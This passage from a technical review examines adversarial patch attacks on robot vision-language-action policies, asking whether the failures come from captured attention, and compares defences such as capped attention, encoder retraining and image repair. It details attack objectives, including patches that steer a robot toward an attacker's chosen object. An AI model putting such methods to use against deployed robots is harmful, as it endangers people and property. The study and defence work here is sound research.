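Yin and Zhang varied the size of their patch from 0% to 8% of the image. The failure rate was between 70% and 80% with a 2% patch, between 80% and 90% at 3%, and reached 100% in all four suites at 5%. On OpenVLA's grid, those three sizes correspond to roughly 5, 8 and 13 tokens. If all background tokens have equal scores, a 5-token patch takes half of a head's attention on the image when each of its tokens scores 3.9 higher than a background token. A 13-token patch needs a difference of only 2.9.

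The sweep is therefore consistent with the softmax arithmetic, but also with other explanations. A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels to work with, injects more content and hides more of the scene. A matching curve for random patches would help separate these effects, but Yin and Zhang do not provide one. Xu and colleagues also found that failures increased with patch size in OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

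A sharp rise in failures doesn't imply a sharp rise in attention. Tae and Lee kept the patch the same size and limited how far its pixels could change from their starting values. The patch caused failures on at most 8.2% of solvable tasks when the limit was 5% of the full pixel range, and on 97% when it was 10%. They did not measure attention at these settings, so the jump in failures could come from attention, from the refinement steps that follow, or from the loop between the robot and its camera.

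Printed patches also work on real robots. Yin and Zhang tested a tabletop arm on five tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. The average task success rate fell from 71.6% without a patch to 23.0% with one. Stacking cubes, which needs precision, had the largest relative drop, from 66% to 14%. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues put an 18-centimetre printed patch in front of a different robot. Task success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. In the earlier study by Taowen Wang and colleagues, the attack with a printed patch succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials, although the same kind of attack had reached 100% in simulation.

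None of the three describes a trial with a random printed patch. In Yin and Zhang's simulations, a random patch did about a third as much harm to OpenVLA as the optimised one. Some of the fall from 71.6% to 23.0% may therefore come from putting any large, unfamiliar pattern in the workspace. The physical tests show that the failures also occur on real robots, but they include no measurements of attention.

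### Transfer between models

Some results show that a patch made for one model transfers almost completely to another, while others show almost no transfer. If patches captured attention through a weakness common to all these models, a patch made for one should often work on another.

A patch made on one model can be very effective against closely related models. Taowen Wang and colleagues made patches on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Long suite and tested them on the versions fine-tuned for the other three suites. The strongest UADA patch made all three versions fail every time. Another, made on real-world images with the general OpenVLA model, also caused a 100% failure rate in all four simulated suites.

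When Fu, Jiang and colleagues repeated that last test with the same type of attack, the same source of real images and the same family of target models, OpenVLA failed in only 36% of episodes, compared with 32% for random noise. Random patches did little harm in either study, so placement alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the studies. The two teams must have made or applied the optimised patches differently, but it isn't clear from either paper how.

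The patch that Fu, Jiang and colleagues designed for transfer did much better. It was made on real images with OpenVLA and caused an average failure rate of 64% across 12 models of three types. The rate still depended heavily on the target model. It was almost 100% for the OpenVLA versions and 74% for UniVLA, another type of robot policy, though only 18% for the UniVLA model trained on Goal. CronusVLA, which uses several frames instead of one, failed in 18% of episodes, up from 10% with random noise.

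Xu and colleagues used each model to make patches before it was fine-tuned for LIBERO, then applied them to the fine-tuned version. OpenVLA's failure rate was 75%, compared with 47% for random noise. π0's was 24%, only about 5 points higher than for random noise. Tae and Lee found even less transfer from π0 to the newer π0.5. A small patch made for π0 broke 0.4% of π0.5's solvable tasks, and a larger one broke 8.9%. A patch made for π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's solvable tasks.

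Yin and Zhang describe their results on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 as strong transfer. However, they also assume an attacker with access to the target model's gradients, so the failure rates may come from patches made separately for each model. In that case, the results would show that all three models are vulnerable, but not that one patch works on all of them.

Weak transfer between models doesn't rule out attention capture. A patch's keys have to match a model's learned queries, and two vulnerable models may require different keys. Versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned from the same starting weights probably keep similar query and key matrices, which would help patches transfer between them. But π0 and π0.5 are also related, since both build on the vision-language model PaliGemma, and patches barely transfer from π0 to π0.5. None of the transfer tests measured attention in the target model, so a patch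 that failed to transfer could have stopped capturing attention, or it could have captured attention without making the robot fail.

### Patches where attention is already high

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues place a patch over the block of image tokens that receives the most attention from the instruction. Their attacker sees only the beginning of an episode and must then leave one fixed patch in place. On LIBERO-Goal, this placement caused more failures than a random position with the rest of the attack unchanged.

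The result supports the idea that attention maps help identify which parts of the image matter. It is weak evidence for hijacking, though, because a patch in a highly attended place may cover information the task needs, and the model would then lose that information even if every attention weight stayed the same. A patch there also starts with a large share of the attention, so its content can reach the output without any rise in its attention score. Choosing the position from the latest image worked slightly better than averaging over earlier ones (81.0% failure against 77.7% when the attacker had seen 30 frames), as one would expect if the important regions shift as the robot moves.

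The attack rewards a patch for changing the arm's path and for moving the attention of the instruction's nouns away from where it was, but it doesn't require that attention to land on the patch. In the example maps, the strongest attention from words such as "bowl" and "book" moved to the background or to areas beside the patch. The objects apparently lost attention without the patch becoming the main target, so evidence can lose weight even when the patch doesn't capture attention in the sense used here. For this to happen, the patch must have changed the queries or keys of other tokens, not only its own attention scores.

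In the Long suite, the patch usually changed the robot's predicted direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees in the first image where it appeared. As with the phantom grasp, the first decisions were already wrong, and these large errors could then compound. Spatial tasks were harder to disrupt than most, which Xiaofei Wang and colleagues attribute to short, constrained movements that let the robot correct small deviations. They treat the shift in attention as a proxy for a change in how the model links words to objects, and explicitly not as a causal explanation of its decisions.

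## Whether captured attention causes the failure

Premise 6 is that a patched model would have succeeded if the evidence had kept its attention weight. Capture and failure often occur together in robot policies, but at least three explanations fit that pattern.

1. Displacement causes the failure. The patch takes weight from the evidence, and the model acts wrongly because too little evidence reaches the output.
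2. Injected content causes it. The extra weight carries the patch's own content into the output, and that content pushes the action elsewhere.
3. Capture is a by-product. The patch corrupts image features, including those outside its own area. The corrupted features cause the failure and also happen to shift attention.

Only the first explanation supports the full argument. The earlier formula for a head's output held the other tokens' values fixed, so it left no room for the third. A more general version does. Let $A$ and $V$ be the attention weights and values for the clean image, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta V$ the changes that the patch makes to them. The head's output then changes by

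$$(A+\Delta A)(V+\Delta V) - AV = \Delta A\,V + A\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,\Delta V.$$

The first term puts new weights on old content, which is displacement. The second is changed content at the old weights, which is how corrupted features would act if attention played no part. The third is changed content that arrives because the weights changed too, which is injection through capture. (The match is not perfect. A patch placed where attention is already high also injects content through the second term.)

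In the earlier example, a misleading sticker changed a head's output from (6, 2) to (1.2, 8.4), and the robot reached right instead of left. Suppose the bare table under the sticker had a value of (0, 0) and an attention weight of 0. The three terms are then (−4.8, −1.6), (0, 0) and (0, 8). The first term, displacement, would by itself leave an output of (1.2, 0.4), which still points left, so the third term makes the robot reach right.

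Measuring these terms requires intervening inside the model. Most attack papers instead compare patches made with different objectives, which is weaker evidence.

### Two ablations with opposite results

Yin and Zhang tested the parts of their attack, VASA, separately on OpenVLA. They optimized one patch only to draw attention from the action queries, and another only to disrupt image features and weaken the match between image and instruction. The attention-only patch caused far more failures in all four LIBERO suites, so Yin and Zhang conclude that attention hijacking is the main cause of the failures.

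Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. EDPA, which has no attention term, made OpenVLA fail every time, as did the complete VASA attack. UADA and UPA, which target the robot's actions, caused failure rates of 97.9% and 98.8%. The weaker version in the ablation has a similar goal to EDPA, so it may have done badly because of how the team formulated it. VASA beat EDPA on OpenVLA-OFT and π0, but the two attacks differ in more than the attention term.

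The ablation also can't separate displacement from injection. A patch made only to attract attention still has value vectors, and the more attention weight it attracts, the more of its content the model takes in. The experiment varied the attacker's goal, and either mechanism could have caused the failure once the patch met that goal.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* points the other way. Its attack, UPA-RFAS, includes a term called Patch Attention Dominance. For each of the words that attend most to the clean image, let $\hat a_j$ be the share of its attention to the image that falls on token $j$, averaged over heads and the last layers, and let $\hat a'_j$ be the same share with the patch present. The patch's gain is

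$$d_P = \sum_{j \in P} (\hat a'_j - \hat a_j).$$

The term rewards a large gain by the patch, penalises any total gain by the rest of the image, and encourages the patch to gain more than any other single token by some margin. Since the shares sum to one, the rest of the image gains exactly $-d_P$, so the penalty is zero whenever the patch gains attention. The term does not require that attention to come from the mug rather than the wall.

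The attack also has feature terms, which push the image tokens away from their clean values before they reach the language model, and a semantic term, which makes the patch's features more like words for actions and directions and less like the instruction. Lu, Yu and colleagues removed the terms in turn, made patches on the original OpenVLA with real-world images, and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT. The table gives success rates in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The average without a patch was 97 percent.

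| Version of the attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 69 | 74 | 76 | 27 | 61.50 |
| No attention term | 68 | 67 | 77 | 38 | 62.50 |
| No semantic term | 69 | 72 | 81 | 32 | 63.50 |
| No feature terms | 90 | 86 | 94 | 73 | 85.75 |

Each average comes from 400 episodes, so a difference of up to about seven points could be chance. Removing the attention term weakened the attack by only one point, which could easily be chance, and on Object tasks the attack was slightly stronger without it. Removing the feature terms weakened the attack by 24 points, far more than chance would likely explain. The patch that kept only the attention and semantic terms left success at about the level Xu and colleagues found with random patches on the same type of model, though the two teams placed their patches differently.

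This is evidence against the attention term, but less clearly against attention capture as the cause of the failure, because Lu, Yu and colleagues don't report how much attention each version of the patch received. The feature terms may already produce capture, in which case a separate reward for it would add little even if capture caused every failure.

The team doubted that capturing attention was enough to change behaviour consistently, so it added the semantic term. The choice of words for that term mattered. Task success under attack was 61.5% when the patch's features resembled both action and direction words, 71.25% with action words only and 75% with direction words only. Both partial versions were weaker than an attack with no semantic term, which is odd if the term simply adds useful content. Perhaps optimising the patch for poorly chosen words works against the feature terms.

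### Attacking the same model or a different one

Yin and Zhang tested whether capturing attention was enough on its own, while Lu, Yu and colleagues tested whether the attack needed it when everything else was present. If an attacker has two effective routes, either can be sufficient without being necessary. The real conflict is between Yin and Zhang's attention-only patch, which did severe damage, and the UPA-RFAS patch without feature terms, which did little.

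Yin and Zhang's attacker has white-box access to the target model, including its gradients. The UPA-RFAS ablation measured transfer, in which the attacker makes the patch on one model and uses it on another. A patch that matches the first model's queries may not match the second's, but visual features seem to carry over better. Lu, Yu and colleagues found that a linear map from one model's visual features explained about 65% of the variation in the other's. They report no such comparison for attention. It is therefore plausible that an attention objective would work with white-box access but fail in transfer.

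That explains why the UPA-RFAS patch was weak without its feature terms, but it doesn't show that captured attention causes white-box failures. When Lu, Yu and colleagues attacked the model they had used to make the patch, the strongest version of UADA, which has no attention term, cut success to 0%. Their own attack left success at 0.5% with simulated training images and 2.75% with real ones. White-box attacks can evidently break OpenVLA with or without a reward for attention.

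Nobody has run Yin and Zhang's ablation on a model the patch was not made for, or the UPA-RFAS ablation on the model its patch was made for. Even then, both comparisons would need attention measurements for every patch.

### Capture without an attention objective

DRIFT, EDPA and UADA never reward attention, yet their patches all drew it in the measurements and maps described earlier.

Capture is therefore a common result of making a patch harmful, which is consistent with all three explanations. Optimising a patch for failure might produce capture because capture helps cause the failure, or the patch might disturb image features so much that attention moves as well. EDPA's first-layer maps show that the image features had changed before the language model attended to them, but they don't show whether the change in attention added to the harm.

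One experiment by Tae and Lee on π0 bears on how long the evidence must be missing. They showed the policy the patch in only one of its ten refinement steps and a clean image in the other nine. When the patch appeared in an early step, the error in the predicted direction first shrank and then grew about threefold, although the action tokens could read a clean image by then. An error can evidently persist within a chunk of actions after the patch has stopped taking any attention. Displacement could still have caused the first error, and Tae and Lee measured the size of the error, not whether the robot failed its task.

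### Patches that resemble a robot arm

If a patch's content matters, its appearance may hint at what that content is. UADA's patches often look like a gripper. Lu, Yu and colleagues regard the resemblance as overfitting to one robot, which they think makes patches transfer poorly. Fu, Jiang and colleagues instead see it as a clue to a weakness that many models share, the need to locate their own arm before planning a movement.

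The VLA-Hijack attack is designed to make the image features differ from the clean ones, especially where the vision encoder attends most, and to make the patch's features resemble those of a robot arm. It doesn't reward attention to the patch, but in the one example with an attention map, attention moves from the real arm to the patch.

An ordinary photograph of an arm gives some support to the idea of a false body. Across 12 models of three types, it caused failure in 23.5% of episodes, compared with 16.1% for random noise and 18% to 21% for the older optimised attacks, which were made on real-world images. But nearly all of the photograph's advantage came from OpenVLA. On the eight models of the other two types, the failure rate averaged 10.2% with the photograph and 8.2% with noise. Most of the older attacks also caused more failures than the photograph when they were made on simulated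 images instead.

The ablation gives the false-body account less support. Without the term that disrupts the existing features, the attack transferred hardly better than the baselines, although the patch still imitated an arm. Fu, Jiang and colleagues reason that the real arm then dominates the model's attention and competes with the false one. Alternatively, the disrupted features may cause most of the attack's effect. The disruption term applies to the whole image and concentrates on whatever the encoder attends to most, which may include background tokens that act as attention sinks.

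UPA-RFAS also lost most of its ability to transfer without its feature terms, and its patches don't look like arms. Together, the two ablations support the view that corrupted features are the main cause of failure in transfer attacks. They also suggest how a robot could lose track of its arm without attention moving away from it. If the patch changes the arm's image tokens, the policy can give them their usual attention and still read the wrong position from them.

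If the false-body account is right and the robot plans from the patch's position, moving the patch left or right should shift the arm's error in a predictable direction. We wouldn't expect that shift if the robot had merely lost sight of the mug. Failure rates can't test this prediction because they don't measure the direction of the error.

### Patches that change the written reasoning

Some policies produce intermediate reasoning before they act, which makes another step in the causal chain visible. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked three such policies. MolmoAct predicts depth and a path for the arm, GraspVLA predicts a box around the object and a grasp position, and InstructVLA writes a subtask in words. The attacker does not change the instruction but tries to make the robot handle a different object, such as a knife when the user asked for an apple.

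The team first tested how much the reasoning controls the action, with no patch present. They paired the reasoning from one task with the instruction from another. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. Neither of the other two models clearly favored one task. InstructVLA completed the reasoning's task in 16.4% of trials and the instruction's in 13.4%, while MolmoAct completed them in 12.9% and 16.3%, respectively.

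They then compared patches optimized to produce the attacker's chosen reasoning, the attacker's chosen action, or both. None was optimized to attract attention. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the attacker's task.

| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Action only | 9.7 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning only | 49.5 | 4.0 | 69.0 |
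| Both | 48.1 | 33.7 | 75.8 |

In MolmoAct and GraspVLA, changing the reasoning was enough to redirect the robot in many trials. With the reasoning-only patch, InstructVLA generated the attacker's subtask, but its movements degenerated into repetition. A test with a printed patch showed a similar gap between reasoning and action. The patch corrupted at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot carried out the attacker's whole task in five.

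In this study, when the user asked MolmoAct for an orange and the attacker wanted a coke can, attention moved from the orange to the can, not to the patch as in all the other studies. The can's pixels had not changed, so the patch must have altered the queries or the features of other tokens. A model planning a path to a can would be expected to attend to the can, so the shift in attention may be a result of the false goal. If so, restoring the orange's attention weight might not change the goal. Huang and colleagues illustrate the shift with one layer in one scene but say it holds across layouts and models.

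The patches also depended on wording. When the user rephrased the instruction, the attacker's success rate fell from 72% to 54% on MolmoAct and from 67% to 16% on InstructVLA. A region that only took attention from everything else should be less sensitive to phrasing. However, steering a robot to a particular object is harder than making it fail, so these patches are only loosely comparable to untargeted ones.

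### Swapping weights and values

An experiment that varies attention weights and values separately would test the three explanations directly. In a simulator, the experimenter can render the same moment with and without the patch and run both images through the model, using the same starting noise for a policy like π0. Two further runs combine the weights from one image with the values from the other. The first uses the clean weights with the patched values. The second uses the captured weights with the clean values, which extends the earlier value-replacement test from the patch to every token. Repeating this at every decision would show whether the robot completes its task under each combination.

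| Cause of the failure | Clean weights, patched values | Captured weights, clean values |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Succeeds | Fails |
| Injection through capture | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Corrupted features at ordinary weights | Fails | Succeeds |

The first run restores the clean weights, which gives the evidence its share of attention back but also shuts out most of the patch's content. Success in this run alone would therefore not show whether displacement or injection caused the failure. If both runs fail, either there are two sufficient causes or the damage passes through something other than the edited attention layers. The vision encoder has its own attention layers, so the swap would have to cover the encoder and the language model separately.

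Some published work does part of this. Lovisotto and colleagues put a clean token back into DETR, which restored the token's key and value together. *AtPatch* (2026) corrects attention maps in backdoored classifiers, which an attacker has trained to respond to a trigger. The correction lowered the success rate of one such attack on images of handwritten digits to zero without reducing ordinary accuracy. This test resembles the first run and has the same ambiguity.

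*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closest by running both halves inside an image encoder. It studied world action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do. Its patch covers about 6.5% of the input and is trained only to cause a large change in the encoder's output. The patch reduced the success rate of one such model, FastWAM, from 97.7% to zero over 40 LIBERO tasks, while a random patch reduced it to 81.5%.

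The encoder contains a self-attention layer in which every position can attend to every other. Less than 1% of the change caused by the optimised patch, measured by squared size, lay outside the patch's own area before that layer, and 71% did after it. With a random patch, the share outside stayed below 1%, so attention was spreading the optimised patch's effect across the picture.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues then restored the clean weights, the clean values, or the whole output of the attention layer, while keeping the rest of the patched computation. In all three cases, about a third of the change remained, both in the encoder's output and in the robot's predicted actions. Because restoring the weights or the values alone worked about as well as restoring the whole output, $\Delta A\,V$ and $A\,\Delta V$ in the formula above contributed little by themselves. Most of the effect came from $\Delta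 A\,\Delta V$, which was also the largest term when the team measured it. The remaining third bypassed attention and stayed mostly near the patch.

This is the pattern that injection through capture would produce, and two other results support that explanation. First, positions across the image received nearly the same change, as they would if each attended to the same content in the patch. Displacement would have removed different content from each position, depending on what it had attended to before. Second, the team inserted typical keys and values from the patched area into the encoding of a new, clean image and recomputed the attention. This closely reproduced the spread of the real patch, so the keys and values in that small area were nearly sufficient to cause it.

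The result doesn't settle the question for OpenVLA or π0. It concerns attention between image positions inside an encoder, before any instruction or action token attends to the image. The language model then receives encoder output that is corrupted throughout, which is the third explanation. The same patch could therefore work by injection in the encoder and by corrupted features in the language model. Lu, Jiang and colleagues also measured changes in features and actions during the swap, not whether the robot succeeded. Tae and Lee's patch made nearly every task fail with a modest average change in π0's actions, so a third of the original change might still be enough to cause failure.

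None of the robot studies described here has run both halves of the swap on attention from words or action tokens to the image. An experimenter could test displacement more simply, without a patch, by moving attention weight from the bowl's image tokens to a blank part of the table in a clean run and checking whether π0 closes its gripper within the first few steps. The amount moved should match the DRIFT measurement, in which the bowl's tokens lost at most about a third of their weight on average. For comparison, Shi and colleagues cover the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background in turn. If a patched robot fails because it has lost information about the bowl, it should behave much like one whose bowl is covered.

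## Changes to attention and training that limit capture

A defence that only restored the evidence's attention weight would test premise 6 well, because it would prevent the robot's failure only if displacement had caused it. The published defences change more than that. Some limit how much weight a token can take, which also limits how much of its content gets through. Others retrain the network that produces the image tokens, or alter the picture before any attention layer reads it. A fair test of any of them needs an attacker who knows the defence and makes new patches against it, since patches made for an undefended model may fail for trivial reasons.

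### Limiting the weight of a single token

Gu and colleagues proposed the simplest remedy, smoothed attention, which flattens the attention weights by raising the softmax temperature above 1. They reasoned that an attacked patch holds nearly all the weight, so flattening should bring a head's output closer to what it would have been on the clean image. They report that smoothing made DeiT and LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, harder to fool, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Swin gained almost nothing, probably because its local windows already limit which other patches an attacked patch can affect.

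In the mug example, raising the temperature from its normal value to 2 increases the mug's weight from 0.05 to 0.16 when the sticker scores 5, but reduces it from 0.67 to 0.51 when there is no sticker. An attacker can also offset the higher temperature by doubling the sticker's score lead, if the model's matrices allow a lead that large.

Yuan and colleagues developed a more targeted version for models that label every pixel. It replaces each score $s$ with

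$$s' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{1+|s|}+1\right)\ln\frac{(N-1)\,c}{1-c},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is the largest weight that any one token may have. The fraction $s/(1+|s|)$ always lies between −1 and 1, so the new scores lie between 0 and the logarithm. That logarithm is the lead that a single token needs to take a share $c$, by the formula derived earlier from the softmax. The team set $c$ to 0.3. It also deleted half of the attention weights at random, during use as well as training, so that a patch would sometimes drop out. The cap did most of the work. On the segmentation model SegFormer, the overlap between the model's output and the attacker's chosen labelling fell from 49% to 47% with random deletion alone, 34% with the cap alone and 34% with both.

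Yuan and colleagues also tested smoothed attention, allowing a direct comparison. In the table, "accuracy" is the overlap with the correct labels on clean pictures, and "attacker's overlap" is the overlap with the attacker's labels on patched ones. All figures are percentages. The Nonlocal model is a convolutional network with a global attention layer.

| Model | Accuracy, no defence | Smoothed | Capped | Attacker's overlap, no defence | Smoothed | Capped |
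|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 32.0 | 14.6 |
| Segmenter with ViT | 49.7 | 44.8 | 49.1 | 70.4 | 57.0 | 53.8 |
| UPerNet with DeiT | 45.4 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 79.2 | 75.1 | 51.7 |
| SeMask with Swin | 49.4 | 45.9 | 48.6 | 30.6 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| UPerNet with Swin | 47.6 | 47.4 | 46.8 | 22.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 |

The cap limited the attack more than smoothing did in every model and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.8 points, whereas smoothing lowered Segmenter's accuracy by almost five points. However, it is easier to stop a model from producing the attacker's labels than to keep its predictions correct. SegFormer labelled 82% of pixels correctly on clean pictures and 8% on patched ones. On patched pictures, it labelled 14% correctly with the cap and 3% with smoothing.

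One reason may be that the cap applies to each token separately. The patch in these tests measured 150 by 150 pixels, which would fill about 81 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. On a grid of 1,024 tokens whose background scores are near 0, 81 tokens at the highest permitted score would together still take 64% of the attention weight. Such a cap should work better against a sticker that fills only one or two tokens.

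The cap also makes the attacker's search harder, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. The slope of $s/(1+|s|)$ at a score of 10 is 1/121 of its slope at 0, so an attack that follows gradients gets little guidance there. Yuan and colleagues tried ten attacks, including Attention-Fool, Patch-Fool and two of their own that target the attention matrix. Against the capped DeiT model, their two attention attacks reached an overlap of 37% and 39%, while their default attack reached 52% and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong general attacks, reached 60%. An attack designed to beat a defence should do at least as well as a general one, so the two attention attacks probably missed the defence's weak point.

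All these experiments keep the softmax, so they don't show how well a null slot, a gate on each head's output or sigmoid attention would resist a patch. Based on the earlier arithmetic, a null slot would probably reduce displacement somewhat, while sigmoid attention would probably remove direct displacement but could allow more injection. A gate could help only if the model learned to close it when a patch takes over the head. Comparing these designs would require separate patches for each type of attention, because a patch made for a softmax model may fail on a sigmoid model only because its keys are wrong for that model.

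### Retraining the vision encoder

Defences for robot policies have mostly left the attention rule alone and changed what it reads. Xu and colleagues, who made the EDPA attack, retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder to give nearly the same image tokens with and without a patch. Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the retrained one, $v$ a clean image and $v'$ the same image with a patch. The training minimises

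$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v')-E_0(v)\rVert^2.$$

The first term preserves the encoder's ordinary behaviour, and the second pulls the patched image's tokens back to the values they have without the patch. The team kept changing the patch during training so that the encoder wouldn't learn to ignore just one patch. Because the encoder's output stays close to the original, the rest of the robot policy can use it without retraining.

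Attention-protective fine-tuning, or APFT, is the defence that Yin and Zhang built alongside their VASA attack. It starts with two copies of OpenVLA. A frozen "teacher" sees short sequences of clean images, and a "student" sees the same sequences with a VASA patch. The training adjusts only the student's vision encoder, using four targets:

- The student's image tokens should point in the same directions as the teacher's.
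- Its action queries should spread their attention over the image as the teacher's do.
- Image tokens in regions relevant to the instruction should keep the same similarities to one another.
- Attention should shift from one moment to the next as it does in the teacher.

The attention target is the average

$$\frac{1}{KH|Q|}\sum_{t,h,q} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P_{t,h,q}\,\Vert\,\hat P_{t,h,q}\big),$$

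where $P$ and $\hat P$ are the teacher's and student's attention over the image, for $K$ moments, $H$ heads and a set $Q$ of action queries. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they have no tokens in common. This target covers only image tokens, so it doesn't directly control how much weight goes to the instruction or a text sink.

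The table compares failure rates, in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Xu and colleagues reported the feature-matching figures, except the one for VASA. That figure and all the others come from Yin and Zhang.

| Patch | No defence | Feature matching (Xu and colleagues) | APFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 26.8 | 23.3 |
| Random | 49.5 | 27.2 | 24.1 |
| UADA | 97.9 | 78.3 | 25.0 |
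| UPA | 98.8 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| EDPA | 100 | 65.8 | 25.7 |
| VASA | 100 | 96.6 | 25.9 |

Yin and Zhang's feature matching figures for patched Spatial and Goal tasks are identical to those of Xu and colleagues, but their figures for the Object and Long suites differ. Some of these match those Xu and colleagues report for a different attack, so Yin and Zhang may have copied the wrong rows. The differences change the averages by up to seven points but don't affect the ranking.

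APFT brought the failure rate under every attack to within three percentage points of the rate with no patch. Neither APFT nor feature matching slows the robot down after training. In the robot-arm trials with a printed VASA patch, feature matching raised the average success rate from 23.0% to 40.6%, and APFT raised it to 67.4%, close to the original policy's 71.6% with no patch. Yin and Zhang did not test the retrained policy on the arm without a patch, so the effect of retraining on the arm's ordinary performance is unknown.

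Both methods removed most of the harm that random patches did to OpenVLA. An encoder can't restore pixels that a patch has covered, although it may guess some of the missing content from the surroundings. Most of the harm in these two studies therefore probably came from the patch disturbing the image tokens rather than hiding an object.

Yin and Zhang tested APFT against new VASA patches made with access to the retrained encoder's gradients, and the 25.9% comes from those patches. This is a stronger test than Xu and colleagues describe, since they don't mention remaking any patches after retraining. But the student had trained on VASA patches, so the attacker still had the goal that the training had prepared it for. Yin and Zhang do not report remaking UADA or EDPA patches against APFT. An attacker who ignored attention and aimed directly at the robot's actions might do better.

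### What the recovery says about attention

APFT's success seems to strongly support the attention argument, particularly because removing the attention target worsened results so much. The table gives average failure rates in percent for different versions of the training.

| Version of APFT | No patch | Random patch | VASA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four targets | 23.3 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
| No attention target | 23.8 | 44.6 | 87.5 |
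| Attention target only | 33.5 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| No feature target | 31.6 | 34.9 | 44.4 |
| No similarity target | 23.5 | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Similarity target only | 27.9 | 59.8 | 81.6 |
| No target for shifts in attention | 23.5 | 24.6 | 28.6 |

The attention target clearly improves the training, but that doesn't show that captured attention made the robot fail. The language model that computes the attention stays frozen, so the student can match the teacher's attention only by producing different image tokens. Because the language model derives both keys and values from those tokens, an encoder that cleans them up will tend to restore the evidence's attention weight, remove the patch's misleading content and repair corrupted features outside the patch together. APFT should therefore help whether the failure came from displacement, injection or corrupted features.

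The attention target may also help for a reason unrelated to capture. Plain feature matching penalises errors of the same size in a token's vector equally, even those in directions the language model barely uses. Matching attention penalises errors that the frozen queries and keys are sensitive to. It could therefore lead the encoder to fix the errors that matter to the policy, even if the shift in attention was only a by-product of those errors.

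The results for the version with only the attention target are harder to explain by displacement alone. It failed in 54.4% of patched episodes and 33.5% of unpatched ones, so the patch still raised the failure rate by about 21 points in a model trained to attend as if the patch weren't there. But the training may not have restored attention completely. Yin and Zhang show maps in which attention returns to the gripper and target, but they don't report measured attention mass for this version or any other.

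A more informative comparison would replace the attention target with one that matches the values or the robot's final actions, and keep the rest of the training the same. If either worked as well, the benefit would not be specific to attention. Combining the clean weights with the patched values, as described in the previous section, would then show what the remaining failures depend on.

### Compressing or repairing the picture

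JPEG compression can also clean a camera image before it reaches the model, by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. Tae and Lee tested it against their DRIFT patch at five quality settings. At a quality of 75 or above, the patch caused 75% to 100% of solvable tasks in the Spatial and Object suites to fail. Below about 50 to 60, it caused at most 12% to fail in the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. In the Long suite, it still caused 16% to 21% to fail at the lowest quality, perhaps because a weakened patch has more chances to cause a fatal error during a longer task.

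Compression requires no training and little computing time. Without a patch, the policy's success rate ranged from 71% to 100% across suites and settings, compared with 87% to 98% without compression, so some settings may have hurt ordinary performance. Some of the protection also depended on the attacker not expecting compression. When Tae and Lee included compression at quality 50 while making the patch, the patch's success rate rose from 2% to 28.7%, still far below its near-total success without compression. They did not measure attention in these tests, so compression may have weakened the patch's keys, its content or both.

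A more elaborate approach uses attention to find the patch. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, leave OpenVLA unchanged and edit the suspicious part of each camera image. Their method works in three stages:

1. It tracks where the vision encoder's class token keeps attending over time. It discounts the arm and gripper, whose positions it calculates from the robot's joints, and marks up to five of the remaining regions as suspects.
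2. It tries nine edits on each suspect region, including blurring, greying out and filling in from the surroundings. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and make the policy more certain of its next action. A different kind of edit must also leave attention over the rest of the picture looking much the same.
3. It keeps the chosen edit for 20 control steps, unless a check fails, and then tests it again alongside new candidates.

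Without any patch or defence, OpenVLA succeeded in 69% of episodes. In tests of 240 episodes per attack, RECLAIM raised task success from 0% to 53% under UADA, from 3% to 54% under EDPA, from 0% to 55% under UPA-RFAS and from 9% to 38% under UPA. PAD, an older patch-removal method that uses a separate image-segmentation model, reached 41% under UADA. APEX, another patch-removal method, averaged 47.5% on the Object and Goal suites, compared with 67.5% for RECLAIM.

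Attention alone was a poor patch detector, because objects that the task needs also attract attention. A rule that removes whatever stands out can therefore remove the evidence along with the patch. When Zhu and colleagues blanked out every suspect region without testing the edits, task success under the UADA attack was only 7%. The choice of edit also mattered, since greying out regions gave 37.5% success and filling them in gave 48%, both below the full method.

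The defence reduces success on long tasks when the patch is harmless. With a patch made by shuffling the pixels of the UADA patch, it lowered success in the Long suite from 43% to 18%. With a plain grey patch, it lowered success from 53% to 28%. Across the other three suites, the losses were about three points. The defence also raised the average decision time from 265 to 549 milliseconds, and every twentieth step, when it compares all its candidates, took almost six seconds. PAD averaged 2.4 seconds at every step.

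RECLAIM helped a second policy, NORA, much less. It raised NORA's success rate under UADA only from 37% to 40%, although the rate was just 61% with no patch. Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and might use a patch that does damage without holding the class token's attention. A patch on the gripper, like the one in DRIFT, would also sit in the area where RECLAIM discounts attention.

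The result is limited as evidence about the cause of failure, for the same reason as APFT's. The edits cut the patch's share of the encoder's attention by about 81% on average, but they did so by changing the patch's pixels, which also changes its content.

### Masks with a guarantee

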